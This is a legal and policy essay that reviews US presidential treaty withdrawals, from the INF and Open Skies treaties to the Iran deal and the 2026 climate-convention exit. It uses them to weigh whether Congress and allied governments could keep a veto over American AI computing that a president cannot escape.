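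From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF treaty with the 9M729 cruise missile, which Russia denied. Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave, citing the Russian missile and China, which was free to build such weapons because it had never joined the treaty. The announcement surprised allies in Europe and Asia. Washington had planned to give notice on 4 December, but it postponed this by 60 days after the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and other European leaders asked for more time to persuade Russia to comply, according to press reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2020).

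The delay led to one last negotiation in January 2019. Russia offered to display the missile if the United States would demonstrate that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire offensive cruise missiles. The United States refused because seeing the missile would not show how far it could fly. The extra 60 days helped Washington keep the alliance together, though they did not save the treaty. By February, NATO's secretary general could say that all the allies supported the withdrawal. Merkel said that the United States and Russia had cancelled a treaty essentially designed for Europe, and that the Europeans were "left sitting there", according to *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019).

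On 2 February 2019 the Trump administration gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty and suspended its obligations under it. It argued that Russia's material breach released the United States from those obligations immediately under customary international law. The treaty formally lasted until 2 August, but the United States no longer considered itself bound by it. Russia also suspended its participation.

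An American president could try the same with a compute veto. If he accused an ally of a serious breach, he could immediately stop asking for the allies' consent and treat the notice period as a formality. The law would make this harder in a treaty with nine founders than it was in the INF Treaty. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a state specially affected by a breach may suspend a multilateral treaty only in its relations with the offender. To suspend it towards everyone, the state must show that the breach radically changes the position of every party. A president might well claim this if an ally had misused its key.

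In the defence act for fiscal 2018, Congress ordered the Pentagon to start developing a new ground-launched cruise missile in response to Russia, but its attitude later changed. After the notice of withdrawal, Senator Jeff Merkley introduced a bill to deny money for flight-testing, buying or deploying the banned missiles, though Roll Call's *Democrats could stymie nuclear arms race after US leaves pact* (2019) judged that Congress could do little to stop the withdrawal. In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 116–19*, Frankel proposed that Congress call the exit, announced without proper consultation, a serious breach of its constitutional role.

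In December 2019, four months after the United States left the INF treaty, the House and Senate agreed to bar spending on buying or fielding the missiles it had banned during fiscal 2020, according to Breaking Defense (2019). The defence publisher Janes quoted wording from the bill that also covered research but lifted the restriction once the defence secretary had sent Congress a report. On either account, Congress could delay some of what withdrawal allowed, but this did not restore any obligation to Russia or the allies.

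Deployment would have been slow anyway, since the Pentagon expected to need about 18 months after its first test to field a cruise missile and at least five years to field a ballistic one. But the first test came on 18 August 2019, only 16 days after the treaty ended (Bugos, 2019, *U.S. Completes INF Treaty Withdrawal*). The Pentagon could test that soon because it fired an existing naval missile, the Tomahawk, from an existing type of launcher fixed to a trailer. Compute is more like this test than like the silos in Alaska, which had to be built, because a president who escaped a veto would already have the chips.

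After the United States left the INF Treaty, Putin promised not to deploy short- or intermediate-range missiles in Europe or Asia unless the United States did so first. NATO almost immediately rejected his invitation to reciprocate, according to Liang's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (2025). The US Army took a ground-launched missile system to the Philippines for exercises in 2024, and Russia announced the end of its moratorium on 4 August 2025, as The Kyiv Independent reported in *Russia abandons moratorium on deployment of short, intermediate-range missiles*.

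The Europeans, meanwhile, came to want the weapons themselves. In 2024 President Biden and Chancellor Olaf Scholz agreed that an American battalion with Tomahawks and other long-range missiles would go to Germany. No treaty backed the plan, and the Trump administration cancelled it in May 2026 after a quarrel with Scholz's successor over the war in Iran, according to The Irish Times' *US move on long-range missiles creates problems for Europe* (2026). Two months later Germany agreed to buy its own Tomahawks, Bulleri reported in *Deutschland kauft Tomahawk-Marschflugkörper in den USA* (2026). A buyer can keep using missiles after the supplier changes policy, at least until they need parts.

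### The Treaty on Open Skies

The Treaty on Open Skies, in force since 2002, limited secrecy by letting its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's entire territory and share the pictures. It had 34 members by 2020 and was especially useful to smaller European states that had no spy satellites. A member could leave on six months' notice without giving a reason, and the other members would then hold a conference on the consequences.

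Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the American withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty on 21 May 2020, and the United States gave formal notice the next day. He accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border and of refusing a flight over a military exercise. He said the United States might stay if Russia returned to compliance. France, Germany and other European members shared some of the complaints but regretted the decision and said they would keep applying the treaty. The members held a conference on the withdrawal in July, and the United States left on 22 November 2020.

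The president had ignored a 2019 statute, described by the Congressional Research Service, that required him to tell Congress at least 120 days before giving notice to the other members. If he had told Congress on 21 May, he could not have given notice before 18 September, and the six-month notice period would have ended in March 2021, two months after Biden took office. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, so Biden could have cancelled the withdrawal.

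Biden might not have used the chance to rejoin. In May 2021 his administration told Russia that it would not return to the treaty, again citing Russian violations, and the Air Force retired the two aircraft it had used for the flights. Russia had by then begun its own withdrawal, after failing to get the guarantees it wanted that the remaining members would not pass pictures of Russia to the United States. It left in December 2021. The European members had kept the treaty in force, but within thirteen months of the American exit it no longer covered its two largest military powers.

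### The Iran deal and its lost benefits

The nuclear deal of July 2015, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran's production of nuclear material in return for sanctions relief. For fifteen years Iran was to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below weapons grade, and to hold no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched uranium. The other participants were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, China, Russia and the European Union. The State Department told Congress that the plan was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement and that nobody had signed it.

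Congress had a chance to reject the plan in 2015 under a review law, but Senate Democrats blocked the attempt. The same law required the president to certify regularly that Iran was complying and that sanctions relief remained justified. When Trump stopped certifying in October 2017, Congress had 60 days to restore sanctions by a fast procedure but did not do so. On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States was leaving the plan. He objected that its limits would expire and that it ignored Iran's missiles and its wars in the region. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to the limits.

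No clause in the Iran nuclear deal required Trump to wait before withdrawing. The Treasury gave companies 90 or 180 days to wind up their business, depending on the sector, and on 5 November 2018 the United States reimposed the last of the sanctions it had lifted under the deal. The wind-down periods protected companies with existing contracts but gave Iran and the Europeans no right to contest the decision.

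Britain, France and Germany needed to preserve Iran's economic benefits to keep it within the deal's limits. They could keep their own sanctions lifted but had no way to make companies trade with Iran. American secondary sanctions threaten to exclude foreign firms from the US market and financial system if they do business with Iran. In August 2018 the European Union updated a 1996 regulation, the Blocking Statute, to forbid European companies from obeying the renewed sanctions, but most large companies feared American penalties more than European ones. The French oil company Total, which said American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing, gave up its share in an Iranian gas field.

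The three governments also tried to bypass the banks. In January 2019 they founded INSTEX, a Paris company meant to offset payments within Europe. A European importer of Iranian goods would pay a European exporter owed money by Iran, and a counterpart company in Iran would arrange matching payments there, so no money needed to cross the border. INSTEX completed only one transaction, for medical goods, in March 2020, and its shareholders closed it in 2023.

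Iran kept to the limits for a year after the American exit, then began to exceed them in stages. Inspectors estimated that by June 2025 it held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. The Europeans had formally kept the agreement in place for several years but could not deliver the economic benefits Iran had bargained for.

### How the snapback worked

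The Europeans kept a way to restore UN sanctions on Iran, because the plan's negotiators had written it into a legally binding Security Council resolution. Resolution 2231 of 2015 ended the earlier UN sanctions but included a procedure, known as "snapback", for bringing them back. Any state participating in the plan could notify the Council of what it considered significant non-performance. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically.

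A permanent member of the UN Security Council can normally veto sanctions. Under this procedure, it could veto only the continuation of sanctions relief, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. France or Britain could restore the sanctions without winning a vote, though this option was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

The United States was the first to try to use snapback, the mechanism it had helped design for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. In August 2020, more than two years after leaving the nuclear deal, the Trump administration argued that the United States still counted as a participant because the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal listed it by name. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and the Council took no action. By leaving the deal, the United States had lost the power to restore the sanctions.

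Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure on 28 August 2025, two months after Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief received four of the nine votes it needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay for six months also received four votes, and the UN sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China called the step invalid, which made full enforcement unlikely, but they had no procedure to reverse it.

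This offers some encouragement to supporters of an allied veto. The snapback survived the American withdrawal because it was in a separate legal instrument, and it worked even though the Council could not agree. An expiring chip licence would use the same default. But the snapback reimposed sanctions on Iran, which had stayed in the plan when the United States left. The Europeans had no comparable way to penalise the United States for leaving in 2018.

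### The January 2026 withdrawals and the way back

On 7 January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would withdraw from more than 60 international organisations and agreements that it called "contrary to the interests of the United States". The most prominent was the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty under which governments negotiated the Paris Agreement. The convention requires a year's notice, so the United States remains a party until January 2027 at the earliest. It would then become the only country to have left.

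The Senate had approved the convention unanimously, and Congress had continued to fund related programmes but had passed no law against leaving. In *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, Nevitt and Patel (2026) regard the exit as probably a fait accompli, then ask whether a later president could rejoin alone.

Rejoining is easy as far as other countries are concerned. A state becomes a party to the convention 90 days after depositing its instrument, and it can join the Paris Agreement 30 days after that. A president who took office in January 2029 could therefore restore both memberships by May. American law makes rejoining harder, because today's Senate would be unlikely to approve the convention as it did in 1992.

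Nevitt and Patel discuss three routes for rejoining the treaty, which the law professor Jean Galbraith has identified. The president could ask the Senate again, rejoin without legislative approval, for example by executive agreement, or rely on the consent the Senate gave in 1992. They prefer the last route. The 1992 resolution has no expiry date and does not limit its authorisation to one unbroken period of membership, so they think the consent survives a withdrawal. They add that courts reluctant to review a president's decision to withdraw would probably be just as reluctant to review a decision to rejoin.

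The opposing argument is that the Senate consented to one particular ratification, and that President George H. W. Bush used up this consent when he ratified the treaty. Rejoining would then be a new treaty commitment and would need a new vote. The resolution's silence on rejoining does not settle the matter, since senators in 1992 had little reason to think about a departure and return decades later. Nevitt and Patel also accept a practical objection, which is that Congress could cancel the old consent by statute, and the later law would then bind the president. No court has decided which reading is right.

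If the Senate's original consent survives withdrawal, a president would not need another 67 votes to rejoin a compute treaty that a predecessor had left. The Senate could remove the doubt by stating in its original resolution that its consent also covers re-entry. But a treaty among nine founders would be harder to rejoin than the climate convention, which is open to almost any state. Unless the treaty guaranteed a former member's return, the allies would have to agree to it, and they might demand stricter terms because the United States had already left once.

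Biden was able to return the United States to the Paris Agreement within weeks of his inauguration because nobody else had to consent. But he negotiated for more than a year to revive the Iran deal and failed. One obstacle was that Iran wanted a guarantee that the next president would not leave again, which Biden could not give. The ABM and INF treaties ended for everyone when the United States left, so no later president could rejoin them.

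Re-entry also depends on a change of leader. If a president used AI to stay in power, there would be no successor to restore the veto. Even if an ordinary election brought in a new president who restored the legal veto, this would not remove copies of model weights that the previous government had decrypted while the United States was outside the treaty.

### What the exits imply for a compute veto

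| Agreement | Exit clause | Notice and effect | Reason stated | Congress | Partners | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Six months, after "extraordinary events" | 13 Dec 2001; 13 June 2002 | Missile threats from hostile states and terrorists | House refused to force a vote; some members sued | Russia offered changes and refused a joint exit | Work on silos within days; Russia dropped START II |
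| INF Treaty | Same | 2 Feb 2019, with immediate suspension; 2 Aug 2019 | Russian breach | Restricted missile spending after the exit | Allies won a 60-day delay | First missile test after 16 days |
| Open Skies | Six months, no reason needed | 22 May 2020; 22 Nov 2020 | Russian breaches | Required advance notice, which the president did not give | Europeans kept the treaty going | Russia left in 2021 |
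| Iran deal | None | 8 May 2018; sanctions back by 5 Nov 2018 | Limits too short and too narrow | Had declined to restore sanctions itself in 2017 | Blocking Statute, INSTEX | Iran exceeded the limits; UN sanctions returned in 2025 |
| UN climate convention | One year | Announced 7 Jan 2026; effect Jan 2027 at the earliest | Contrary to US interests | No law against leaving | Other members remain | Dispute over re-entry |

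In the three treaty cases, the full notice period ran, and the president who had given notice was still in office when it ended. No court or ally stopped any of the four exits. The notice periods limited presidents less than their length suggests. The Bush administration prepared for new construction during the ABM notice period, and the Trump administration suspended its INF obligations at the start of that treaty's notice period. If an allied veto over AI compute required six months' notice of withdrawal, a president would probably also use those months to prepare for the exit or stop complying early.

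These cases are a biased sample because they include only exits that presidents completed, so they can't show how often advisers, allies or legislators have talked a president out of leaving. The 60-day delay Merkel obtained suggests that allies have some influence on timing. The INF and Open Skies exits were easier to defend because Russia had arguably been violating both treaties. A president who ended a compute veto while the allies were complying would lack that excuse, although the United States left the ABM treaty without it.

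The largest difference from a compute veto is that no partner in these cases had a technical means of blocking what the exit freed the United States to do. Russia could not stop the Pentagon from digging silos in Alaska, and Germany could not disable a missile on a Californian island. In the Iran case, the United States held the technical advantage because European companies depended on American banks. A compute veto with divided decryption keys would give partners a way to block the United States, unless the president had already obtained a decrypted copy. The exits are strong evidence against a veto that rests only on promises, but they provide little evidence about one built into the machines, because none of them tested it.

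The withdrawals give some reason to doubt that allies would use a veto over AI compute. After each one, allied governments avoided a serious confrontation with Washington, on which they relied for their defence. They may have held back because resistance would have achieved nothing, in which case real control over the keys would change their behaviour. But if they feared losing American protection, they might hand over the keys when a president asked. An expiring licence would at least require the president to get their signatures again at each renewal.

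## Whether Congress can forbid a withdrawal

Congress had not forbidden any of these exits, but it had tried to delay the withdrawal from Open Skies. President Trump ignored the delay. Three years later Congress passed a stronger law, which bars presidents from withdrawing the United States from NATO on their own. No president has broken that ban, so no court has ruled on it. If such bans are valid, Congress could write one for a compute agreement and keep the allies' veto in force against a president's wishes.

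### The waiting period for Open Skies

In 2019 the House Armed Services Committee proposed barring the Pentagon, with some exceptions, from spending money on leaving the Open Skies Treaty. The Justice Department objected that the decision to withdraw belonged to the president alone, and Congress settled for a delay. Section 1234(a) of the defence act for fiscal 2020 required 120 days' notice to Congress. It also required the secretaries of state and defence to tell four congressional committees that leaving served national security and that they had consulted the treaty's other members.

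Trump signed the act in December 2019, but said in a signing statement that he would follow the section only where this was feasible and consistent with his "exclusive constitutional authorities". The act also barred using funds to leave NATO. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) notes that the statement used similar terms for both provisions.

By early April 2020 the two secretaries had reportedly agreed to start the withdrawal. That month, Anderson and Vaddi (2020) warned in *When Can the President Withdraw From the Open Skies Treaty?* that Trump might not feel bound by the limits Congress had set. On 22 May the secretaries sent Congress the statements it had asked for and notified the other treaty members of the withdrawal the same day. They had met all of Congress's requirements except the waiting period before giving notice, which was the only requirement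 that could have changed the outcome.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, had cleared this in advance. It explained why four months later in *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020). The president alone negotiates treaties and speaks for the country to foreign governments, and he may refuse to ratify a treaty even after the Senate consents. On this view, giving notice under an exit clause is part of executing a treaty and conducting diplomacy, so Congress can neither prevent nor postpone it. Section 1234(a) would have lengthened the treaty's six-month withdrawal process to ten months.

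In 2020, OLC held that a limit Congress had placed on the president's authority to withdraw was unconstitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service, this seems to have been the first time the executive branch publicly claimed the power as exclusive. Earlier administrations had claimed only that a president could leave a treaty when Congress had not told him otherwise. OLC itself had been more careful in 2018, when it advised that Trump could leave NAFTA without new legislation. Lawfare's *OLC Releases Opinions on the President's Obligations Related to NAFTA* quotes its observation that Congress had "imposed no limits on his authority to withdraw".

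Some members of Congress complained, and one proposed a measure declaring that the withdrawal had broken federal law. It did not pass, and Congress as a body took no action.

### Section 1250A

In January 2019 the *New York Times* reported that Trump had discussed withdrawing from NATO. Three days later eight senators from both parties introduced a resolution to forbid it, according to Broeg's *Leaving the Twilight Zone* (2020). Senators Tim Kaine and Marco Rubio got nearly the same wording into law as Section 1250A of the defence act for fiscal 2024, which President Biden signed in 2023. Rubio is now secretary of state, the official who would normally send a notice of withdrawal.

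Under Section 1250A, the president may not "suspend, terminate, denounce, or withdraw" from the North Atlantic Treaty unless two-thirds of the senators present consent or Congress passes an act allowing it. The section also bars spending federal money on an unapproved exit. The president must consult the foreign affairs committees and, at least 180 days before acting, notify them of any deliberation or decision on leaving. NATO's exit clause requires a year's notice, so a president who obeyed both rules would need about eighteen months to leave.

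Section 1250A stops a president from withdrawing from the treaty on his own, but it also allows withdrawal by an act of Congress, which makes the ban weaker than its reference to two-thirds suggests. A president whose party controls both houses and supports him could withdraw with ordinary majorities and his own signature.

The Biden administration debated whether to question the section's constitutionality and decided to say nothing. This came out in July 2026, when former government lawyers, academics and litigators met congressional staff to plan a lawsuit over a NATO exit. Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal*, which summarises the meeting without naming speakers, reports that this silence could help Congress in court, because a judge might take it as a sign that the executive branch had accepted the law.

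### Would a court hear the case?

If a president gave notice of withdrawal from NATO without asking Congress and someone sued, the government would first argue that the dispute was a political question. It would cite Justice Rehnquist's opinion in *Goldwater v. Carter*, which the court followed when it dismissed *Kucinich v. Bush*, the suit over the ABM Treaty.

The test comes from *Baker v. Carr* (1962), which lists six features of a political question. The two that matter most here are the Constitution's assignment of the issue to another branch and the lack of a legal standard for a judge to apply. Rehnquist relied mainly on the second.

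Section 1250A changes the question before the court because Congress has now taken the formal position that Justice Powell found missing in Goldwater's suit. The court would also have a statute to interpret, which the Supreme Court has since treated as decisive in a similar dispute.

The dispute began when Congress let American citizens born in Jerusalem have "Israel" listed as their place of birth in their passports. The State Department refused to list it because the president's policy was to take no position on sovereignty over the city. Two lower courts called the matter a political question, but the Supreme Court disagreed in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012). It reasoned that judges had only to decide what a statute meant and whether it was constitutional, "a familiar judicial exercise", and did not have to decide the status of Jerusalem.

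In a case under Section 1250A, a judge could likewise decide who may take the United States out of NATO without deciding whether it should leave. The government could still answer that the North Atlantic Treaty, like the Taiwan treaty, is a promise to use military force, which Rehnquist thought was an added reason for courts to stay out. Broeg thinks the government's best argument is another *Baker* factor, an unusual need to adhere to a political decision already made. He replies that the treaty's one-year notice period leaves time to settle the matter while everyone agrees that the country is still a member.

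Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who used to work in OLC, thinks there is a good chance that the political-question doctrine would not block the case. But he concludes in *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?*, published in Executive Functions, that Trump would probably get away with leaving the treaty because it is hard to find anyone who could sue.

### Finding a plaintiff

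To have standing, a plaintiff must show a personal injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. An interest in seeing the president obey the law is not enough, because every citizen shares it.

Members of Congress are the obvious plaintiffs to challenge a withdrawal, but *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) makes it hard for them to sue. Several legislators had challenged a law letting the president cancel individual items of spending. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because they complained of a loss of power by Congress as an institution, not a personal injury. *Kucinich v. Bush* failed on the same ground in 2002. Legislators may have standing if the defendant has completely nullified their votes, but the Court has read this exception narrowly. It has also suggested that legislators stand a better chance when their chamber authorises them to sue on its behalf.

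The Senate's version of Section 1250A included a way to authorize litigation, but House and Senate negotiators removed it. Participants at the Brookings meeting explained that some lawmakers disliked committing Congress to litigation decades ahead, and that the sponsors had to drop the clause or lose the whole provision. As a result, it is not obvious who could enforce the prohibition.

Congress could still authorise a suit after the president gave notice, but this would need a majority in both houses. One house could act alone through a simple resolution. In *United States House of Representatives v. Mnuchin*, the D.C. Circuit allowed the House to sue over spending that Congress had not approved, and Section 1250A contains a funding ban. The participants thought a suit by one house was the more practical route.

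They also discussed a bolder theory. Thirty-four senators can block approval of a treaty, so perhaps thirty-four can claim that a president who withdraws without asking has nullified their votes. This would avoid the need for a majority. But it implies that a treaty can end only with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. That would make part of Section 1250A, the law the senators were trying to enforce, unconstitutional, because that part accepts an ordinary act of Congress instead.

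Private plaintiffs might do better. Probably fewer than a hundred Americans work directly for NATO in jobs open only to citizens of member states, and they could lose those jobs. Old Dominion University and the city of Norfolk appear to have contracts with a NATO command in Virginia, which might give the state a claim. Defence contractors with NATO agreements would lose money, but the large ones are reluctant to sue an administration that buys from them. Participants considered small technology firms with awards from NATO's innovation programme more promising plaintiffs, because the awards make up a larger part of their income.

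A suit challenging the withdrawal would be premature before the notice, and a ruling after the exit might come too late to matter. The challengers' lawyers could shorten the case because the facts would hardly be in dispute. They would also have to expect the government to take any defeat straight to the Supreme Court, where the challengers might get only one chance to argue fully.

### Who would win

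Courts would probably start from Justice Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case. Jackson sorted presidential acts by what Congress had said about them. If Congress has authorised an act, the president's power is at its greatest. If Congress has said nothing, the act falls in a "zone of twilight" where both branches may have authority. If Congress has forbidden the act, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution gives that power to him alone.

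When Carter ended the Taiwan treaty, Congress had neither authorized nor forbidden it, which put him in Justice Jackson's "zone of twilight." A president who left NATO in breach of Section 1250A would be defying Congress, and presidential power would be at its "lowest ebb." The century of unilateral exits would help that president less, because it shows that presidents may withdraw when Congress is silent, not that Congress cannot forbid a withdrawal.

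Presidents can still win in Jackson's third category, however, where they act against the will of Congress. The passport case returned to the Supreme Court as *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), and this time the president won. The Court held that he alone can recognise foreign states, although the Constitution does not mention recognition, and that Congress could not make him contradict his own policy in an official document. This was apparently the first time the Court had upheld a president in that category. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), which concerned presidents' criminal immunity, the Court described a wider set of powers that Congress may not restrict, including recognising foreign states, dismissing executive officers the president has appointed, and discussing prosecutions with the Justice Department.

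The president's best argument starts from the Court's practice of inferring exclusive powers from the structure of the Constitution where the text is silent. Withdrawal resembles recognition, the argument goes, because both require the country to send a single, clear message to a foreign government. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* the Court also discounted a long record of cooperation between presidents and Congress, reasoning that presidents had merely chosen to cooperate. The government could argue the same about the nineteenth-century treaty exits.

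Yoo adds that earlier attempts to bind presidents failed. When the Senate consented to the INF Treaty in 1988, it attached a condition on how presidents could interpret it. The Reagan administration called the condition unconstitutional, ratified the treaty anyway and largely ignored it. Yoo says the Clinton administration also largely ignored a 1995 law on changes to the ABM Treaty. These cases show that presidents can disregard Congress in practice, but they are weaker evidence that presidents have the legal right to do so, since no court ruled on either case.

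Congress's best argument begins with the difference between recognising governments and making treaties. The Constitution gives Congress no part in recognition, but it gives the Senate a part in making treaties, and many treaties touch Congress's powers over war, foreign commerce and spending. Congress has also ordered withdrawals, first in the 1798 statute on the French treaties. As late as 1986, Congress passed an act requiring the secretary of state to end an air services agreement with South Africa, and the Reagan administration objected but obeyed. Goldsmith argues that if Congress can order a president to leave a treaty, it may well be able to forbid him to leave one.

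Broeg also draws support from the framers of the Constitution, who feared that a single executive could be corrupted and wanted foreign governments to find the new republic reliable. He thinks it would be odd if they had required two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty and then let one man discard it even against a statute. This argument fits a compute veto unusually well, since the veto's whole purpose is to keep one man from acting alone.

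OLC also stressed that a president may need to leave a treaty quickly. The Brookings participants answered that most exits are not urgent, and that allies will trust American promises less if each administration can cancel the last one's commitments. They pointed to Britain, where the Supreme Court required Parliament's approval before the government could give notice of leaving the European Union.

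Congress seems to have the stronger case on these precedents. *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* expressly declined to accept that the president has general control over foreign affairs, and it relied on a history of presidents claiming exclusive power that is missing for treaties. Goldsmith, who expects the president to escape review, thinks it "very far from certain" that the justices would agree with OLC. But the current Court has been willing to expand presidential power, and two rulings from this year point in different directions.

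In *Learning Resources v. Trump* the Supreme Court rejected the president's claim to emergency powers over tariffs. Washington Monthly (2026) takes this as a sign that the justices might also enforce the plain words of Section 1250A. On 29 June the Court then decided *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the case on dismissals that Yoo had expected to support a power to leave treaties.

The Court's decision on dismissing officials helps the president somewhat. He had defied a statute, and he won by relying on a power that the Constitution never mentions. The Court's readiness to overturn its 1935 precedent should also worry anyone who relies on old practice to defend Congress's role. *A President Unbound*, an essay critical of the decision, calls it a major lessening of checks and balances. But the lawyers at Brookings, who met less than a month later, still thought that dismissing officials was a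 poor comparison for ending treaties.

### The NATO dispute of 2026

The 2026 war with Iran brought the issue closer to a test than at any time since Congress passed the law. In March Trump said that leaving NATO was "certainly something we should think about" and that he did not need Congress to do it. On 19 March the Republican leader of the Senate, John Thune, said, "I don't think you can make that kind of a decision unilaterally," according to Newsmax. Another Republican, Representative Don Bacon, warned that an exit would start a "civil war" in the party.

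Trump went further on 1 April. He told *The Telegraph* that NATO membership was "beyond reconsideration", and when Reuters asked whether he was considering withdrawal, he answered, "Oh, absolutely, without question" (The New Republic, *Trump Threatens to Leave NATO—but There's One Big Problem*). Senators from both parties replied within a day. Democrat Jeanne Shaheen and Republican Thom Tillis wrote that "Congress will not allow the United States to withdraw from NATO". Republican Mitch McConnell and Democrat Chris Coons recalled that the alliance had gone to war only once, after the attack on America in 2001. Military Times reported both statements in *Bipartisan group of senators vow to keep US in NATO* (2026). The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, promised that the Senate would not vote to leave.

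None of them promised to sue. The New Republic suspected that Republicans in Congress would probably avoid a court fight if Trump went ahead. That matters because either chamber would need a majority of its members to sue.

Trump did not give notice. *The potential US withdrawal from NATO under American law* (2026), published by the Polish research institute PISM after the July NATO summit in Ankara, saw little risk of an exit in the short term but would not rule one out. Its reasons for thinking the risk was low included the long procedure and the unsettled constitutional question. If that is right, Section 1250A may have had some effect without any judge enforcing it, though that effect cannot be separated from the effect of the political consequences of leaving NATO.

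On 24 September, Representatives Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, and Joe Wilson, a Republican, introduced the NATO Shield Act. *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push 'NATO Shield' Bill* (Raufoglu, 2026) reports that a president would have to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering a withdrawal and report on its legal basis and likely consequences. Mondo's *"Zakon o NATO štitu" stupa na snagu?* gives a 48-hour limit for the report. Any step towards leaving would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The bill also contains a funding ban and a fast track for court review, which Section 1250A lacks.

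At the start of October the bill had not become law, and senior officials told Raufoglu that the administration had "no plans" to abandon its NATO allies. So both the claim of exclusive power and the ban on using it remain.

### A statute for compute

A compute agreement would need a law of its own, since Section 1250A covers only NATO. Supporters could draft it with the gaps in that section in mind. In outline it might contain four clauses:

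1. **Exit.** The president may not suspend, terminate, denounce or withdraw from the agreement unless two-thirds of the senators present consent or Congress passes an act that names it.
2. **Money.** No federal agency may spend anything on an unapproved exit, or on buying or running computing that the agreement covers without the allies' consent.
3. **Congress in court.** The lawyers of either chamber may sue in its name without a further vote.
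4. **Private plaintiffs.** Any American company or worker who loses income under the agreement because of an unapproved exit may sue, and the courts must hear the case ahead of others.

The first clause has to cover suspension. One participant at the Brookings meeting proposed amending Section 1250A to treat suspension separately, so that a president facing a real emergency would have an option short of withdrawal. That is sensible for a defence treaty, but in a compute agreement a suspension of a few days might be long enough to decrypt the model weights, and restoring the veto afterwards would achieve little. An emergency clause could instead let the president stop the machines while Congress decides.

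For the same reason, the 30-day rule in the NATO Shield Act would be a poor model. It would let the president act first and withdraw his decision later.

The Senate could write a similar ban into its resolution of consent. A president who then ratified the treaty would have accepted the condition, which would make a later claim of exclusive power look weaker. That acceptance might not stop him, as Reagan's treatment of the INF condition shows. Supporters should avoid the fast procedure that Congress used for NAFTA, because an agreement qualified for it only if the parties could end it on due notice (Office of Legal Counsel, 2018).

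The funding clause would not physically prevent an exit, because a diplomatic note costs almost nothing to send. It would mainly help in court, by letting a chamber of Congress argue that the president had usurped its control over spending, as the House did in *Mnuchin*. Extending the clause to purchases of unapproved computing would also give it some practical force, at least over the government's own contracts.

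The third clause restores what the negotiators removed in 2023. Because it permits Congress to sue but does not require it to, it should meet part of the objection about binding later Congresses. It would be most useful when the president's party holds both houses and no resolution could pass. A hostile majority might still order its lawyers to drop the case, and a court might decide that an old authorisation does not show what the present chamber wants. The case law also suggests that Congress cannot sue merely because someone has broken a statute, and must show an injury to its constitutional powers. Its lawyers would have to argue that the president, by ignoring the ban, had taken over Congress's part in the decision.

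Private plaintiffs are easier to find for a compute agreement than for NATO, provided the drafters plan for them. Most data centre operators would be glad to lose the veto, so the plaintiff has to be someone who profits from it. MacAskill's plan lets companies buy shares in the joint project, and an American shareholder whose stake lost value when the United States left would have a concrete financial injury. So would an American firm with a contract to maintain the allies' keys, if its customer were the project and not a US agency. Such contracts should be spread among small firms that do not depend on federal orders. A statute can create a legal right whose violation counts as an injury, but the plaintiff should also be able to show a real loss.

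The best remedy would probably be a court declaration that the notice was invalid and that the United States had never left. This would avoid a fight over whether a court can issue orders to a president, and would help the allies contest the notice. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, a state can challenge its own consent to a treaty if it gave that consent in manifest breach of a fundamental domestic rule. The Brookings participants asked whether NATO could treat an unlawful notice similarly, and thought an American judgment would make the argument about as strong as possible. They compared this to the World Health Organization's position that the United States has not validly left because it has not paid dues that an American statute made a condition of leaving.

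Allies holding keys to American computing could cite such a declaration as legal grounds for continuing to refuse their signatures. But the declaration may come many months after the notice of withdrawal, and a president who already had usable weights would not need to wait for it.

### A licence law that outlasts the agreement

Congress can avoid much of this litigation by passing a second law that does not mention withdrawal. This law would forbid anyone from running a covered data centre for specified purposes without a current licence signed by a minimum number of named allied governments.

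A president's notice of withdrawal would end the treaty obligation between states but leave this statute in force, because only another act of Congress can repeal it. The Congressional Research Service applies this rule to NATO. If the United States left, laws on matters such as export controls for NATO members, simplified military purchases and special visas would appear to stay in force until Congress changed them.

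However, some of those laws would lose much of their effect even if their text stayed the same. For example, a visa for NATO staff is of doubtful use to a country outside NATO. A licence law should avoid this problem by naming the governments instead of referring to "the parties to the agreement", and by stating that the duty continues after a withdrawal.

OLC's opinion on Open Skies supports this design. OLC objected to Section 1234(a) because it regulated what the president told other countries, which OLC distinguished from ordinary domestic legislation. It accepted that Congress can put treaties into effect at home and create domestic duties that add to a treaty or even conflict with it. A licence rule for data centres is domestic legislation in this sense, and it also regulates commerce. So the strongest official claim of presidential power over treaties does not extend to such a statute.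 The participants at Brookings warned, however, that today's OLC is more aggressive than the one that wrote the opinion.

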